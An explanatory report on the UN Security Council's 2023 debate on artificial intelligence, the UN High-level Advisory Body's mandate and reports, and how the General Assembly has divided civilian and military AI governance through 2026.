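# The UN Security Council's debates on AI and the mandate of the UN AI Advisory Body

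## What happened when the Security Council first debated AI in July 2023?

The United Nations Security Council, which has primary responsibility for international peace and security, held its first formal meeting solely on artificial intelligence (AI) on 18 July 2023. At the meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity to help govern AI and announced a group of expert advisers as a first step. He convened the group in October 2023 as the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, with 39 members serving in a personal capacity. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The Council has discussed AI several times since the 2023 meeting.

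### What the Council can do

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on substance needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting no. On 11 July 2023, the same month as the AI meeting, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on aid deliveries into Syria, according to the United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review* (2023). The veto does not apply to procedural questions. Five days earlier, the Council had let Ukraine take part in a meeting on Iran although China and Russia both voted no, according to *Status Update since our July Forecast* (2023) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

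The Security Council's decisions can bind every UN member, unlike those of the other UN organs. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the UN's founding treaty, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists. If it finds one, it can impose sanctions and, if those are inadequate, authorise force. All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each and no veto. The Assembly may also consider questions of peace and security, but its resolutions on them are only recommendations. A Council rule on AI could therefore bind states that had no part in writing it, whereas an Assembly rule would give every state a say but would not be binding.

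Formal Council meetings have a verbatim record, and members can adopt texts in them. A resolution goes to a vote and may be binding. A presidential statement, which the Council's president reads out, is weaker, and all fifteen members must agree on its wording. Members can also hold informal "Arria-formula" meetings, in which one or more of them invite speakers. These meetings have no official record and produce no decisions. AI had already come up in this setting. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted on the eve of the July debate that China, with Kenya and Mexico, had organised one on emerging technologies in 2021.

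The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and has no vote in the Council, but he can appoint advisers on his own authority. In the AI debate, the United Arab Emirates cited the High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Guterres had created after a proposal from the Emirates and Switzerland five years earlier. Such advisers can make any recommendation they choose, but states don't have to follow it.

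### Guterres's proposal

Britain held the Council's monthly rotating presidency in July 2023 and made a debate on AI one of its main events. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its forecast for the month, the organisation Security Council Report judged the meeting to be part of a wider British campaign on AI. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety later in the year. The forecast listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the investor Kai-Fu Lee as likely speakers, but the outside experts on the day were Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

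In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) began with the harms of AI. He said AI was already helping UN staff monitor ceasefires and identify patterns of violence, but attackers were also using it against critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. He gave no examples of these attacks. He warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to kill on a very large scale, and that malfunctioning systems could create dangers nobody intended.

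He then gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already widely available to the public. AI tools could move around the world leaving very little trace, unlike nuclear material and chemical and biological agents. And private companies led the field to an extent seen in few other strategic technologies. All three reasons count against copying older arms control. Inspectors under the nuclear and chemical treaties check physical stocks and known facilities against what governments have declared. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and its owner is usually a company.

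Guterres still thought states could agree on how to govern AI. They had already agreed on guiding principles for lethal autonomous weapons systems (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action) and on a UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI. He thought the UN was the ideal place to set global standards, so he welcomed calls "from some Member States" for a new UN entity. It would help countries benefit from AI and reduce its risks, and would set up and run any monitoring and governance arrangements that states agreed on. It would also provide expertise to governments, where he saw a "huge skills gap".

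As inspiration he named three existing organisations, which do very different jobs:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects. Its staff visit nuclear sites and check that states have not diverted material from peaceful uses to weapons.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for aircraft, crews and airports. National authorities apply them, and the organisation cannot ground an airline itself.
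- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published science. Governments approve its summaries, and what they do about the findings is up to them.

An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would need access to laboratories and data centres, and the consent of the states that host them. One modelled on the climate panel would need little more than scientists and a small secretariat. The text Guterres's office issued joins the names of his three models with "or", and the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), joins them with "and", but in neither version does he rank them or explain how one body might combine them. The functions he listed draw on more than one of the three. It is therefore unclear whether a government that supported "the new entity" would have been supporting a body with power to inspect or one that writes reports.

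Guterres said he was convening a high-level advisory board "as a first step". Its members would come from several sectors, and it would report on the options for global AI governance by the end of 2023.

### A separate path for military questions

In the same speech, Guterres referred the military questions to member states through a policy brief, the United Nations' *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), which he was about to publish as one of his contributions to a UN summit planned for 2024. In it he recommended that states develop norms, rules and principles for the design, development and use of military AI through a multilateral process that included industry, academia and civil society. He also asked each state to develop a national strategy on responsible AI, and all states to agree on a global framework for the use of AI and other data-driven technology in counter-terrorism.

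He called on states to conclude a legally binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems that work without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The brief adds that the treaty should also regulate all other autonomous weapons, which he did not mention in the speech. The timetable was ambitious. Two years later, *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that the public debate among states still seemed to focus on whether to negotiate a binding instrument at all.

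In the speech, Guterres presented the brief's recommendations and also urged states to agree, as a general principle, that people must always keep control of nuclear weapons.

In July 2023 Guterres presented the advisory group as relevant to security, although the proposed rules for armed forces were to be negotiated separately among states. In the policy brief he suggested that states consider a new global body to mitigate the "peace and security risks" of AI, and he cited the same three organisations as experience to draw on. Two days after the Council meeting, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the launch of the Policy Brief*, he welcomed calls to consider such a body and immediately added that he was convening the advisers "to inform discussions". He did not say in his speech to the Council or at the launch whether the group would examine military uses.

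### Testing, and a working group

Clark focused on measurement. He told the Council that governments could not leave AI to private companies, because companies had the computers, data and money to build the most capable systems and would probably keep setting its direction. He saw danger in both misuse and unpredictability. A system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. Developers also did not understand their own systems well, and users kept finding capabilities that nobody had planned. He compared this to building engines without understanding combustion.

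As a remedy, he proposed testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, possible misuse and safety flaws. He said there were then no standards or even best practices for testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in these ways. Companies therefore knew more than the governments trying to regulate them, and a government could hardly hold a developer to account for a flaw it could not measure. He argued that regulation beginning with "grand policy ideas" and no means of measurement would fail.

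Clark's argument holds up, even though his own company builds these systems and a regime that starts with testing may suit a developer better than one that starts with prohibitions. It also bears directly on Guterres's three models. An inspectorate needs to know what to look for, and a standards body needs tests to write into its standards. Only a body like the climate panel could begin its work without tests. Clark did not say who should run the tests internationally or what role the Council should have in testing.

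Zeng, who said he was giving a personal view, suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security to deal with near-term and long-term challenges. He argued that experts could work more flexibly than diplomats, would reach consensus more easily on scientific and technical points, and could help Council members with their decisions. He said that current AI systems processed information without real understanding, so nobody should trust them to make decisions in place of people. Humans therefore had to keep effective control of all AI-enabled weapons and make the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons. He also told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near term and the long term.

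None of the fifteen members took up the working group in their statements.

### Whether AI belonged in the Council

Security Council Report had expected members to disagree about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI, and they did. Before the meeting, Britain circulated a concept note, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023), which made the fairly modest proposal that members take account of AI in relevant mandates and resolutions and give outside experts a platform. Cleverly told the meeting that AI would affect the Council's work whatever members thought of it, because it could disturb strategic stability, speed up disinformation and help states or armed groups acquire weapons of mass destruction.

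Brazil urged the Council to be cautious about taking up AI. Its ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, opened with a paragraph that ChatGPT had written, then argued that AI differed from other technologies with security implications because developers had made it mostly for civilian use. He said its largest effects would probably come from peaceful applications, so it was premature to view it mainly as a matter of peace and security. He wanted the Council to be ready to respond to incidents, but not to "overly securitize the topic" by concentrating discussion in the Council. Securitizing an issue means treating it as a security threat, which tends to justify exceptional measures and move decisions to security institutions. At the UN, that would move decisions from the General Assembly's 193 members to the Council's fifteen, five of which have a veto. Brazil wanted the General Assembly to host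 the long-term discussion because every member state belongs to it.

The argument is stronger for AI in general than for military AI. Danese himself said that military uses were certain to come, and he asked for swift progress on rules for autonomous weapons. The fact that most AI is civilian does not determine which organ should deal with military AI. The point about membership does apply to military AI, and Ghana made it too. Its representative said that principles for AI should not be left to the Council alone, because the wider membership had an equal stake and limits on the technology would be difficult without global consensus. Ghana also suggested that states voluntarily notify one another about their military AI systems and policies, to reduce the risk of unintended wars.

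Switzerland proposed something close to a division of labour between the Security Council and the General Assembly. Its ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, said the Council had a responsibility to monitor AI and the threat it might pose to peace, and that the Assembly's results on the legal framework should guide the Council. Malta also saw an "anticipatory role" for the Council, but wanted it to push for strong AI governance too.

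China and the United States both accepted that the Council had some role to play on AI, but they disagreed on most other issues. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN and said the Council could study the use and impact of AI in conflicts. He wanted each country to be free to govern AI in a way that suited its own conditions, and he accused "certain developed countries" of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technological progress. He also called for humans to keep the ability to "press the pause button at critical moments" and opposed using AI to seek military hegemony.

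The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, pointed out that the Council already had experience with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. He welcomed further discussion there, including on when and how to act if governments or armed groups misused AI. For military AI, though, he urged all states to endorse the United States' own political declaration, under which any military use must be accountable to a human chain of command. He also demanded that no state use AI to censor or repress people, and China's speech contained no similar demand.

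Russia doubted that the Council should have held the meeting at all. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said the choice of chamber was "not obvious to us" and found no concrete argument in the British concept note that tied AI to international peace and security. He had a point about the evidence, because Woodward's note lists risks, from cyberattacks to the design of weapons of mass destruction, but describes no case in which AI had endangered peace. Its one relevant statistic, on how many peacekeepers saw disinformation as a serious problem, is not about AI. Polyanskiy's own demonstration was weaker. He had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace and security, and the answer he read out named cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Even so, he told the Council that the system agreed with Russia that the connection was "somewhat artificial".

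Russia's representative also argued that existing forums already covered the military questions. A group of governmental experts was addressing lethal autonomous weapons systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and an open-ended working group under the General Assembly was addressing the security of information technology. He said duplicating their work would be counterproductive. Russia also opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and any attempt by states to impose their norms beyond their borders. This position rules out an AI inspectorate with authority over states, and perhaps much weaker bodies too, but it leaves room for a scientific panel.

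No other member addressed the proposed entity so directly, and none endorsed it outright. China came closest, recalling that it was willing to promote an international mechanism open to all countries. Mozambique favoured a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged, and Gabon wanted the UN to develop a regulatory framework with control mechanisms. Guterres had welcomed calls from "some Member States" for such an entity, but those states did not identify themselves in the debate.

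The meeting ended at 12.15 p.m., a little over two hours after it began, without a vote or an agreed text. Security Council Report had forecast that "no outcome is anticipated". No text on AI followed that month either. The UN's review of July lists three Council resolutions (on Yemen, Haiti and the Central African Republic), five press statements on other matters, and no presidential statements. SIPRI nevertheless counts the meeting among the events of 2023 that ended the conventional weapons convention's monopoly on diplomatic talks about AI, which is fair as a description of where diplomats were now talking. Guterres did not need a Council vote to create his advisory board, and he went ahead with it.

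## Was military AI part of the Advisory Body's mandate, and what did the Body say about it?

The terms of reference of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI did not exclude military AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), called for a red line against AI that selects and attacks targets on its own, and supported a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Both positions appear in a one-page text box, and none of the report's seven recommendations is about military AI. One recommendation proposes a UN office to support the other six, and the Body wanted that office to focus on civilian uses.

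### The terms of reference

The Body's twelve-month term began on 26 October 2023. Guterres selected its members from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from 33 countries and from government, business, academia and civil society, and included Yi Zeng, who had addressed the Security Council in July. Carme Artigas and James Manyika were co-chairs. A small secretariat in the office of Guterres's technology envoy supported the work with money from donors.

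As worded, the Body's terms of reference left it free to study both military and civilian AI. The Body annexed them to its final report and to its interim report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023). The Body was to provide analysis and recommendations on "the international governance of artificial intelligence", and the terms, which are about a page long, do not contain the words "military", "weapon", "security" or "civilian". The first report, due by the end of 2023, was to set out options. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could include detailed recommendations on a new international agency.

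Two other clauses could narrow the Body's work. It had to "avoid duplication with existing forums and processes" that dealt with AI, and to respect current UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives".

Countries were already discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum Russia had pointed to in July. SIPRI recounts that these talks went back to 2013. Rival proposals from the Body would have invited Russia's objection about duplication.

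The clause is a weaker reason to avoid other military uses, such as software that helps commanders make decisions. The General Assembly first considered AI in the military domain at its 2024 session, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Until then, groups of states had discussed it outside the UN. The clause does not require an "existing forum" to be a UN one, so those groups might count. The reference to national prerogatives may have mattered more here, since governments closely guard control of their armed forces, but that is an inference.

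The Body was also willing to make recommendations in fields where others were already working. By its own count, three groups of standards organisations had published 117 AI standards by mid-2024, yet it still recommended linking those organisations through an exchange. It could have proposed something similar for military AI. The clauses therefore allowed the Body to leave military AI to others but did not require it to.

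There is little direct evidence of how the members understood their scope. In the interim report they wrote that they interpreted the mandate as covering future as well as present governance, because AI was changing so fast. They did not mention the military there. However, *Jimena Viveros*, a biography of one member published by ICRAC, a committee that campaigns on robotic weapons, describes her as the Body's "Co-Lead for Peace and Security". Viveros also sat on an international commission on military AI. HCSS (2024), a research centre in The Hague, lists another member, the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, among expert advisers on military AI. So the Body had members who knew about military AI, and it gave at least one of them responsibility for the subject.

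Neither report explains why the recommendations leave out military AI. Without an account from the members, the most likely reason is that Guterres had already referred military questions to states through *A New Agenda for Peace*, so the Body made no recommendations on them.

### The interim report

The Body finished its interim report in under two months. In it, the Body called "autonomous targeting and harming of human beings by machines" a red line. It also wrote that there was "credible evidence" of growing battlefield use of AI-enabled systems with autonomous functions, but it cited none.

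Security was less prominent in how the Body organised its work. None of its five working groups or ten cross-cutting themes was about security. An annex listed "National Security" as one of eight subjects for later study, but it was not among the six subjects named for closer attention in the section on next steps. The Body's questions for consultation included how risk assessments should relate to autonomous weapons and who would enforce a red line.

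The interim report described seven functions that international governance should perform, but didn't propose an institution. It arranged the functions by "hardness", or roughly how much authority an institution would need to carry them out. Assessing the science was at the soft end, and security questions came up mostly at the hard end, in functions 6 and 7.

Function 6 was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. The Body justified it by warning that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure, power lethal autonomous weapons, or escape human control. It suggested drawing on how states report nuclear safety incidents to the International Atomic Energy Agency and disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization. It also wanted rules for AI like those central banks use to protect the financial system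 as a whole.

On Function 7, compliance and accountability, the members could not rule out a need for binding global rules and enforcement. They did not want the UN to be the only authority on AI, but thought it had "unique legitimacy" to develop norms in some fields, and gave international security as their example. They came close to saying that the UN's claim to govern AI is strongest for military AI.

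A table in the same report gives an estimated setup time for each task. Scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months, and negotiating norms 24 to 36 months. Enforcement, emergency response (including "off-switches") and verification would each take more than 36 months. Counting from the report's publication, those three would be in place no earlier than December 2026.

The Body then consulted governments, companies and others. According to the final report, the feedback was that states would have to accept treaty obligations before an institution could have powers such as verification and enforcement over AI as a technology, and that nobody had yet made the case for granting such powers. Some of those consulted disagreed and asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

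The Body followed up on "National Security" with three expert sessions on "Peace and security", on 12 April, 29 April and 20 May 2024. No other subject had more than two. The annex lists only the sessions' titles and dates, so readers cannot trace what the experts said into the final text.

### Box 3: "AI and national and international security"

The Body released its final report on 19 September 2024. The report discusses military AI mostly in Box 3, which begins by noting that many AI technologies are "re-purposable" by nature. The box briefly covers police and border control, then turns to armed forces. The risks it lists are new arms races, a lower threshold for conflict, a blurred line between war and peace, the spread of weapons to non-state actors, and departures from the laws of war.

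The members' firmest position was that, on legal and moral grounds, "kill decisions should not be automated through AI". They also wrote that states should commit not to use military AI in ways that break international law. They considered it essential to identify red lines around unlawful uses, including "relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously".

This wording is broader than the interim report's, which was about machines that target and harm people. Taken literally, it would cover an AI system that shoots down incoming missiles without a human decision. It is also broader than the ban Guterres had proposed, which left some autonomous weapons to regulation. The Body did not discuss these differences or define "autonomously". It asked states to set the limit, and they have had the most trouble agreeing on the definition.

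The Body reported that 120 member states supported a treaty. It noted that the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross shared Guterres's 2026 deadline, and it urged states to follow up. It did not propose draft text or take a position on where to negotiate. In June 2026 campaigners were still asking states to start a process towards a binding instrument, for example in Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

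The more practical proposals in Box 3 do not depend on a treaty. International humanitarian law already provides for legal reviews of new weapons. The Body wanted states to build on this by requiring manufacturers, through contracts and other means, to conduct legal and technical reviews of military AI. It also wanted states to develop their own reviews and share what they learned. Governments could start at once because they write the contracts. The weakness is that each government would still judge its own weapons.

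The Body also said that states should reach common understandings on how to test, evaluate and verify military AI. It did not specify who would do the testing, and neither did Jack Clark in his proposal to the Council.

The Body asked for controls over the whole life of a military AI system, including its decommissioning, to keep powerful systems away from criminals and terrorists. Such controls suit a drone or command system that an army owns and eventually scraps, but they would do less about a capable civilian model that a group has copied or downloaded. The Body also suggested that independent advisory boards could scrutinise security and military uses, and that industry should consider ways to prevent misuse.

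Nearly all of this is addressed to states, and none of it gives a task to a UN organ or provides for anyone to check progress. It may not be the view of all 39 members, because the report represents a "majority consensus" and no member had to endorse every point.

### Seven recommendations, none on military AI

The numbered recommendations in the final report are much more specific about institutions:

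1. An international scientific panel to publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks.
2. A policy dialogue at the UN, twice a year, for governments and other interested parties.
3. An exchange to bring together the organisations that write AI standards.
4. A network of centres to train officials and researchers and give them access to computing power and data.
5. A global fund for countries that cannot afford these things.
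6. A framework of common principles for the data used to train AI.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other proposals and advise the Secretary-General.

None of the seven recommendations mentions weapons or armed forces. The executive summary states of the proposed AI office, "The focus should be on civilian applications of AI." It gives no reason, and the corresponding paragraph in the main text omits the sentence. The agencies from which the office might borrow staff include those for telecommunications, education, human rights and development, but not the disarmament office. The list of possible first-year tasks for the office includes nothing military. The UN's press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), summarises all seven recommendations and does not mention military AI.

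The sentence about civilian applications is better evidence that the Body meant to keep the new institutions mostly away from military matters than the lack of a recommendation on military AI. That absence proves little by itself, because the seven recommendations are about institutions, and none is devoted to disinformation or discrimination either, although the Body took both seriously.

The separation was not complete, however, because both the policy dialogue and the scientific panel, as the Body designed them, could have taken up military questions. The Body suggested in a footnote that the disarmament office could contribute to the policy dialogue on "regulating AI in military systems". It also recommended that the panel issue special reports on emerging risks, and did not limit these to civilian risks.

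A civilian focus also fits poorly with what the Body wrote elsewhere. It observed that civilian uses of aviation and shipping technologies are easy to separate from military ones, but that "this is not the case with general-purpose AI". An office for civilian AI would therefore often deal with models that armed forces can use too. The Body also criticised other international initiatives for neglecting the priorities of some regions, and gave the use of AI in armed conflict as one example of a neglected topic.

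### What the Body's experts worried about

At the Body's request, the technology envoy's office polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries between 13 and 25 May 2024. It asked how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months, and listed 14 areas. The final report gives these results:

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
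| --- | --- |
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors, such as terrorists | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems (autonomous weapons excluded) | Under 50% |
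| Unintended interactions among AI systems | Under 50% |

Armed conflict ranked even higher outside the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States. Respondents from the rest of the world gave it an average of 4.20 on a five-point scale, their highest score for any of the 14 areas. Respondents from the Western group gave it an average of 4.03, lower than their scores for disinformation and inequality.

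The organisers invited people from their own and the Body's networks, including participants in the expert sessions, and added others through referrals, so the sample was not random. Three of those sessions were about peace and security, so the poll may have over-represented people who worry about war. The question covered only the period to November 2025, which may help explain the low figures for unintended harms, since some respondents perhaps expected those harms later.

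Even with those reservations, the recommendations do not match the poll. Three quarters of the experts the Body chose were worried about states using AI in war, yet the Body recommended an office focused on civilian AI. The poll did not cover who should deal with the problem, so the Body could consistently share the worry and leave the remedy to other forums. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons, which already had a forum, than for the many other military uses that were only about to get one at the UN.

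### Why the Body did not recommend an agency

The terms of reference had invited the Body to design a new international agency, the kind of entity Guterres had welcomed in July 2023. The Body considered the idea but decided not to recommend an agency "currently". According to the final report, this was mainly because the consultations had not produced a convincing case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce, and because member states had shown little interest in "an expensive new organization". The Body instead proposed what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

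The Body also examined the three organisations that Guterres had offered as inspiration, and found that none could be copied directly. Applying the nuclear model to AI raised the difficulties that Guterres had described in July, and the Body added that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, while it expected AI weapons to be neither. The civil aviation organisation has the advantage of an established technology and a settled network of national regulators. The climate panel was closest to something the Body wanted immediately, an international scientific panel on AI. It was one of the precedents for that proposal, though the Body thought AI needed a different design.

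The closing section, "An international AI agency?", sets out what might change the Body's mind. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with enforcement powers. Possible thresholds were the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which the Body did not see in the AI of 2024. Until then, the scientific panel could keep watch and commission research on the question.

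None of these thresholds is specifically military, and they do not include an arms race in AI weapons or a war that AI helped to start. The threshold of uncontrollable AI corresponds to the kind of harm that worried the polled experts least. This choice is defensible, because a loss of control over AI could overwhelm existing institutions in a way that new weapons might not. But the Body tied the creation of an agency to dangers that were still hypothetical, and relied on the goodwill of states to address a danger that it described as already present on the battlefield.

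The Body warned that, given the speed and opacity of AI, a response that began only after a threat had emerged might come too late. Yet its main precedent, the control of chemical weapons, took 94 years by the Body's own account, from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

The Body thought that an agency, if states created one, could set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states were keeping their obligations. It could also monitor AI systems with the potential to "threaten international peace and security", which would give it the security role that the AI office lacked. The Security Council comes up as part of the nuclear model, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections carry weight partly because the Council may act on violations. The Body did not propose a similar role for the Council in AI.

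## How did governments divide civilian and military AI between UN processes?

Governments have divided AI among three UN processes. The General Assembly's main texts on civilian AI cover only the "non-military domain", as do the scientific panel and global dialogue that the Assembly created in 2025. The Assembly began a separate discussion of AI in the military domain in 2024. Talks on autonomous weapons continue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where in November 2026 states agreed to two more years of work but not to a binding treaty.

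### The "non-military" clauses

The General Assembly separated civilian from military AI before the Advisory Body finished its final report. On 21 March 2024, it adopted resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The resolution covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain".

The Assembly used the phrase again six months later in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Compact limits its objectives, principles, commitments and actions to "the non-military domain". In it, states also decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The Advisory Body had published its final report three days before the Compact was adopted, too late to have much influence on the wording.

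The Compact did not make clear whether its limit to non-military AI also applied to the two new bodies. Negotiators clarified this in the summer of 2025. The second revision of their draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), described only the Compact as non-military. The third revision, of 24 June, added that the resolution itself "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The fourth, of 17 July, extended the limit to everything the two bodies would do. Such drafts do not name the governments that asked for changes, so the motive can only be inferred.

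The UN General Assembly adopted the final version, resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The preamble describes the resolution and "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" as "limited to the non-military domain" and adds that they "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes".

The Advisory Body did not limit its recommended panel and dialogue to civilian AI, and a footnote suggested that the dialogue include contributions on military systems from the UN's disarmament office. Governments accepted both proposals but ruled out that option.

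The clause excludes AI for military purposes and does not mention security. The Panel could not assess an army's targeting software, but the clause does not stop it from writing about a commercial model that helps criminals attack a power grid. The resolution does not define "military purposes", so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers cases such as a civilian model licensed to a defence ministry.

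### What the Panel and the Dialogue can do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel synthesises existing research in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. The Assembly appointed the members early in 2026, according to the SIPRI yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

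The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and others. It meets once a year for up to two days, whereas the Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year. The Assembly chose Geneva for 2026 and New York for 2027. The topics include safe and secure AI and "robust human oversight". The main product is a summary by the two co-chairs, who are to consult governments after the second meeting on "common understandings" about priorities.

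Neither body can make rules, inspect anything or require a company to hand over information. The Assembly may reconsider their terms when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. States could then change the division between civilian and military AI if they agree to.

### Military AI in the General Assembly

On 24 December 2024, three months after adopting the Compact, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI. Resolution 79/239, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI capabilities "in the military domain". The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored it. The Assembly's First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts,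 Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

The resolution asked Guterres to collect states' views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. His report appeared in June 2025. Bruun and colleagues write that he received submissions from 31 states, compared with 73 for a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. They infer that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons than on the rest of military AI. The states that replied saw benefits in intelligence, logistics, cyber defence and peacekeeping, but worried about having less time for targeting decisions, loss of human control, and unintended escalation. Guterres recommended that states take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI as a whole.

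In Resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025, the General Assembly set up only three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to all states as well as companies, academics and campaigners. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but opposed this one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US explanation that the text risked "creating a global governance regime" to put a critical technology under central control. That is a strong objection to three days of talks, but it shows how much the US position had changed in a year.

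On the same day, the Assembly voted on a text about AI in nuclear command systems, which met wider opposition. The text calls for humans to keep control and oversight of those systems, which is close to the principle Guterres had put to the Council in July 2023. According to the United Nations, France, Britain, Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea voted against the text.

| Subject | Body and date | For | Against | Abstaining |
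| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military AI (became 79/239) | First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue (79/325) | Assembly, 26 August 2025 | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| Military AI (80/58) | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons (80/57) | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in nuclear command systems | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
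| Non-military AI and development | Second Committee, 25 November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

A third resolution on military AI passed the First Committee on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. Nguyen (2026) reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, on the South Korean government's website, that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. This is the closest states have come to the process Guterres asked for.

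The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has opened a centre on AI, peace and security. In October 2026 it announced a forum on military AI at the centre and work on voluntary guidelines for industry, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said that all five permanent members of the Security Council had helped to fund the centre, including Russia and the United States, which vote against resolutions on the subject.

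### Autonomous weapons and the 2026 target

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons are older and narrower. A group of governmental experts has led them since 2017. Its latest mandate, for 2024 to 2026, was to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states did not have to decide in advance whether it would be binding.

The experts agreed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Support grew for two tiers of rules, much as Guterres had proposed in 2023. Much of the dispute was about definitions. India, Japan and Singapore, for example, wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, while most states thought "identify" would make the scope too narrow. Bruun and colleagues trace such disagreements to each state's interest in which weapons a future instrument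 would exclude.

Governments also disagreed about human control. Austria and Pakistan argued that existing law already implicitly requires it. The United States regarded human control and judgment as useful guidance on how to comply with the law, not as legal requirements. The disagreement matters because a treaty would mostly spell out existing duties on the first view but create new ones on the second.

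Support for negotiations grew nonetheless. In September 2025, 42 parties to the convention said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By August 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in favour, 66 of them parties to the convention. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair later said that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a text by 128 countries that defined the weapons and was a first step towards treaty talks. The text has no legal force. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported that 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject in October.

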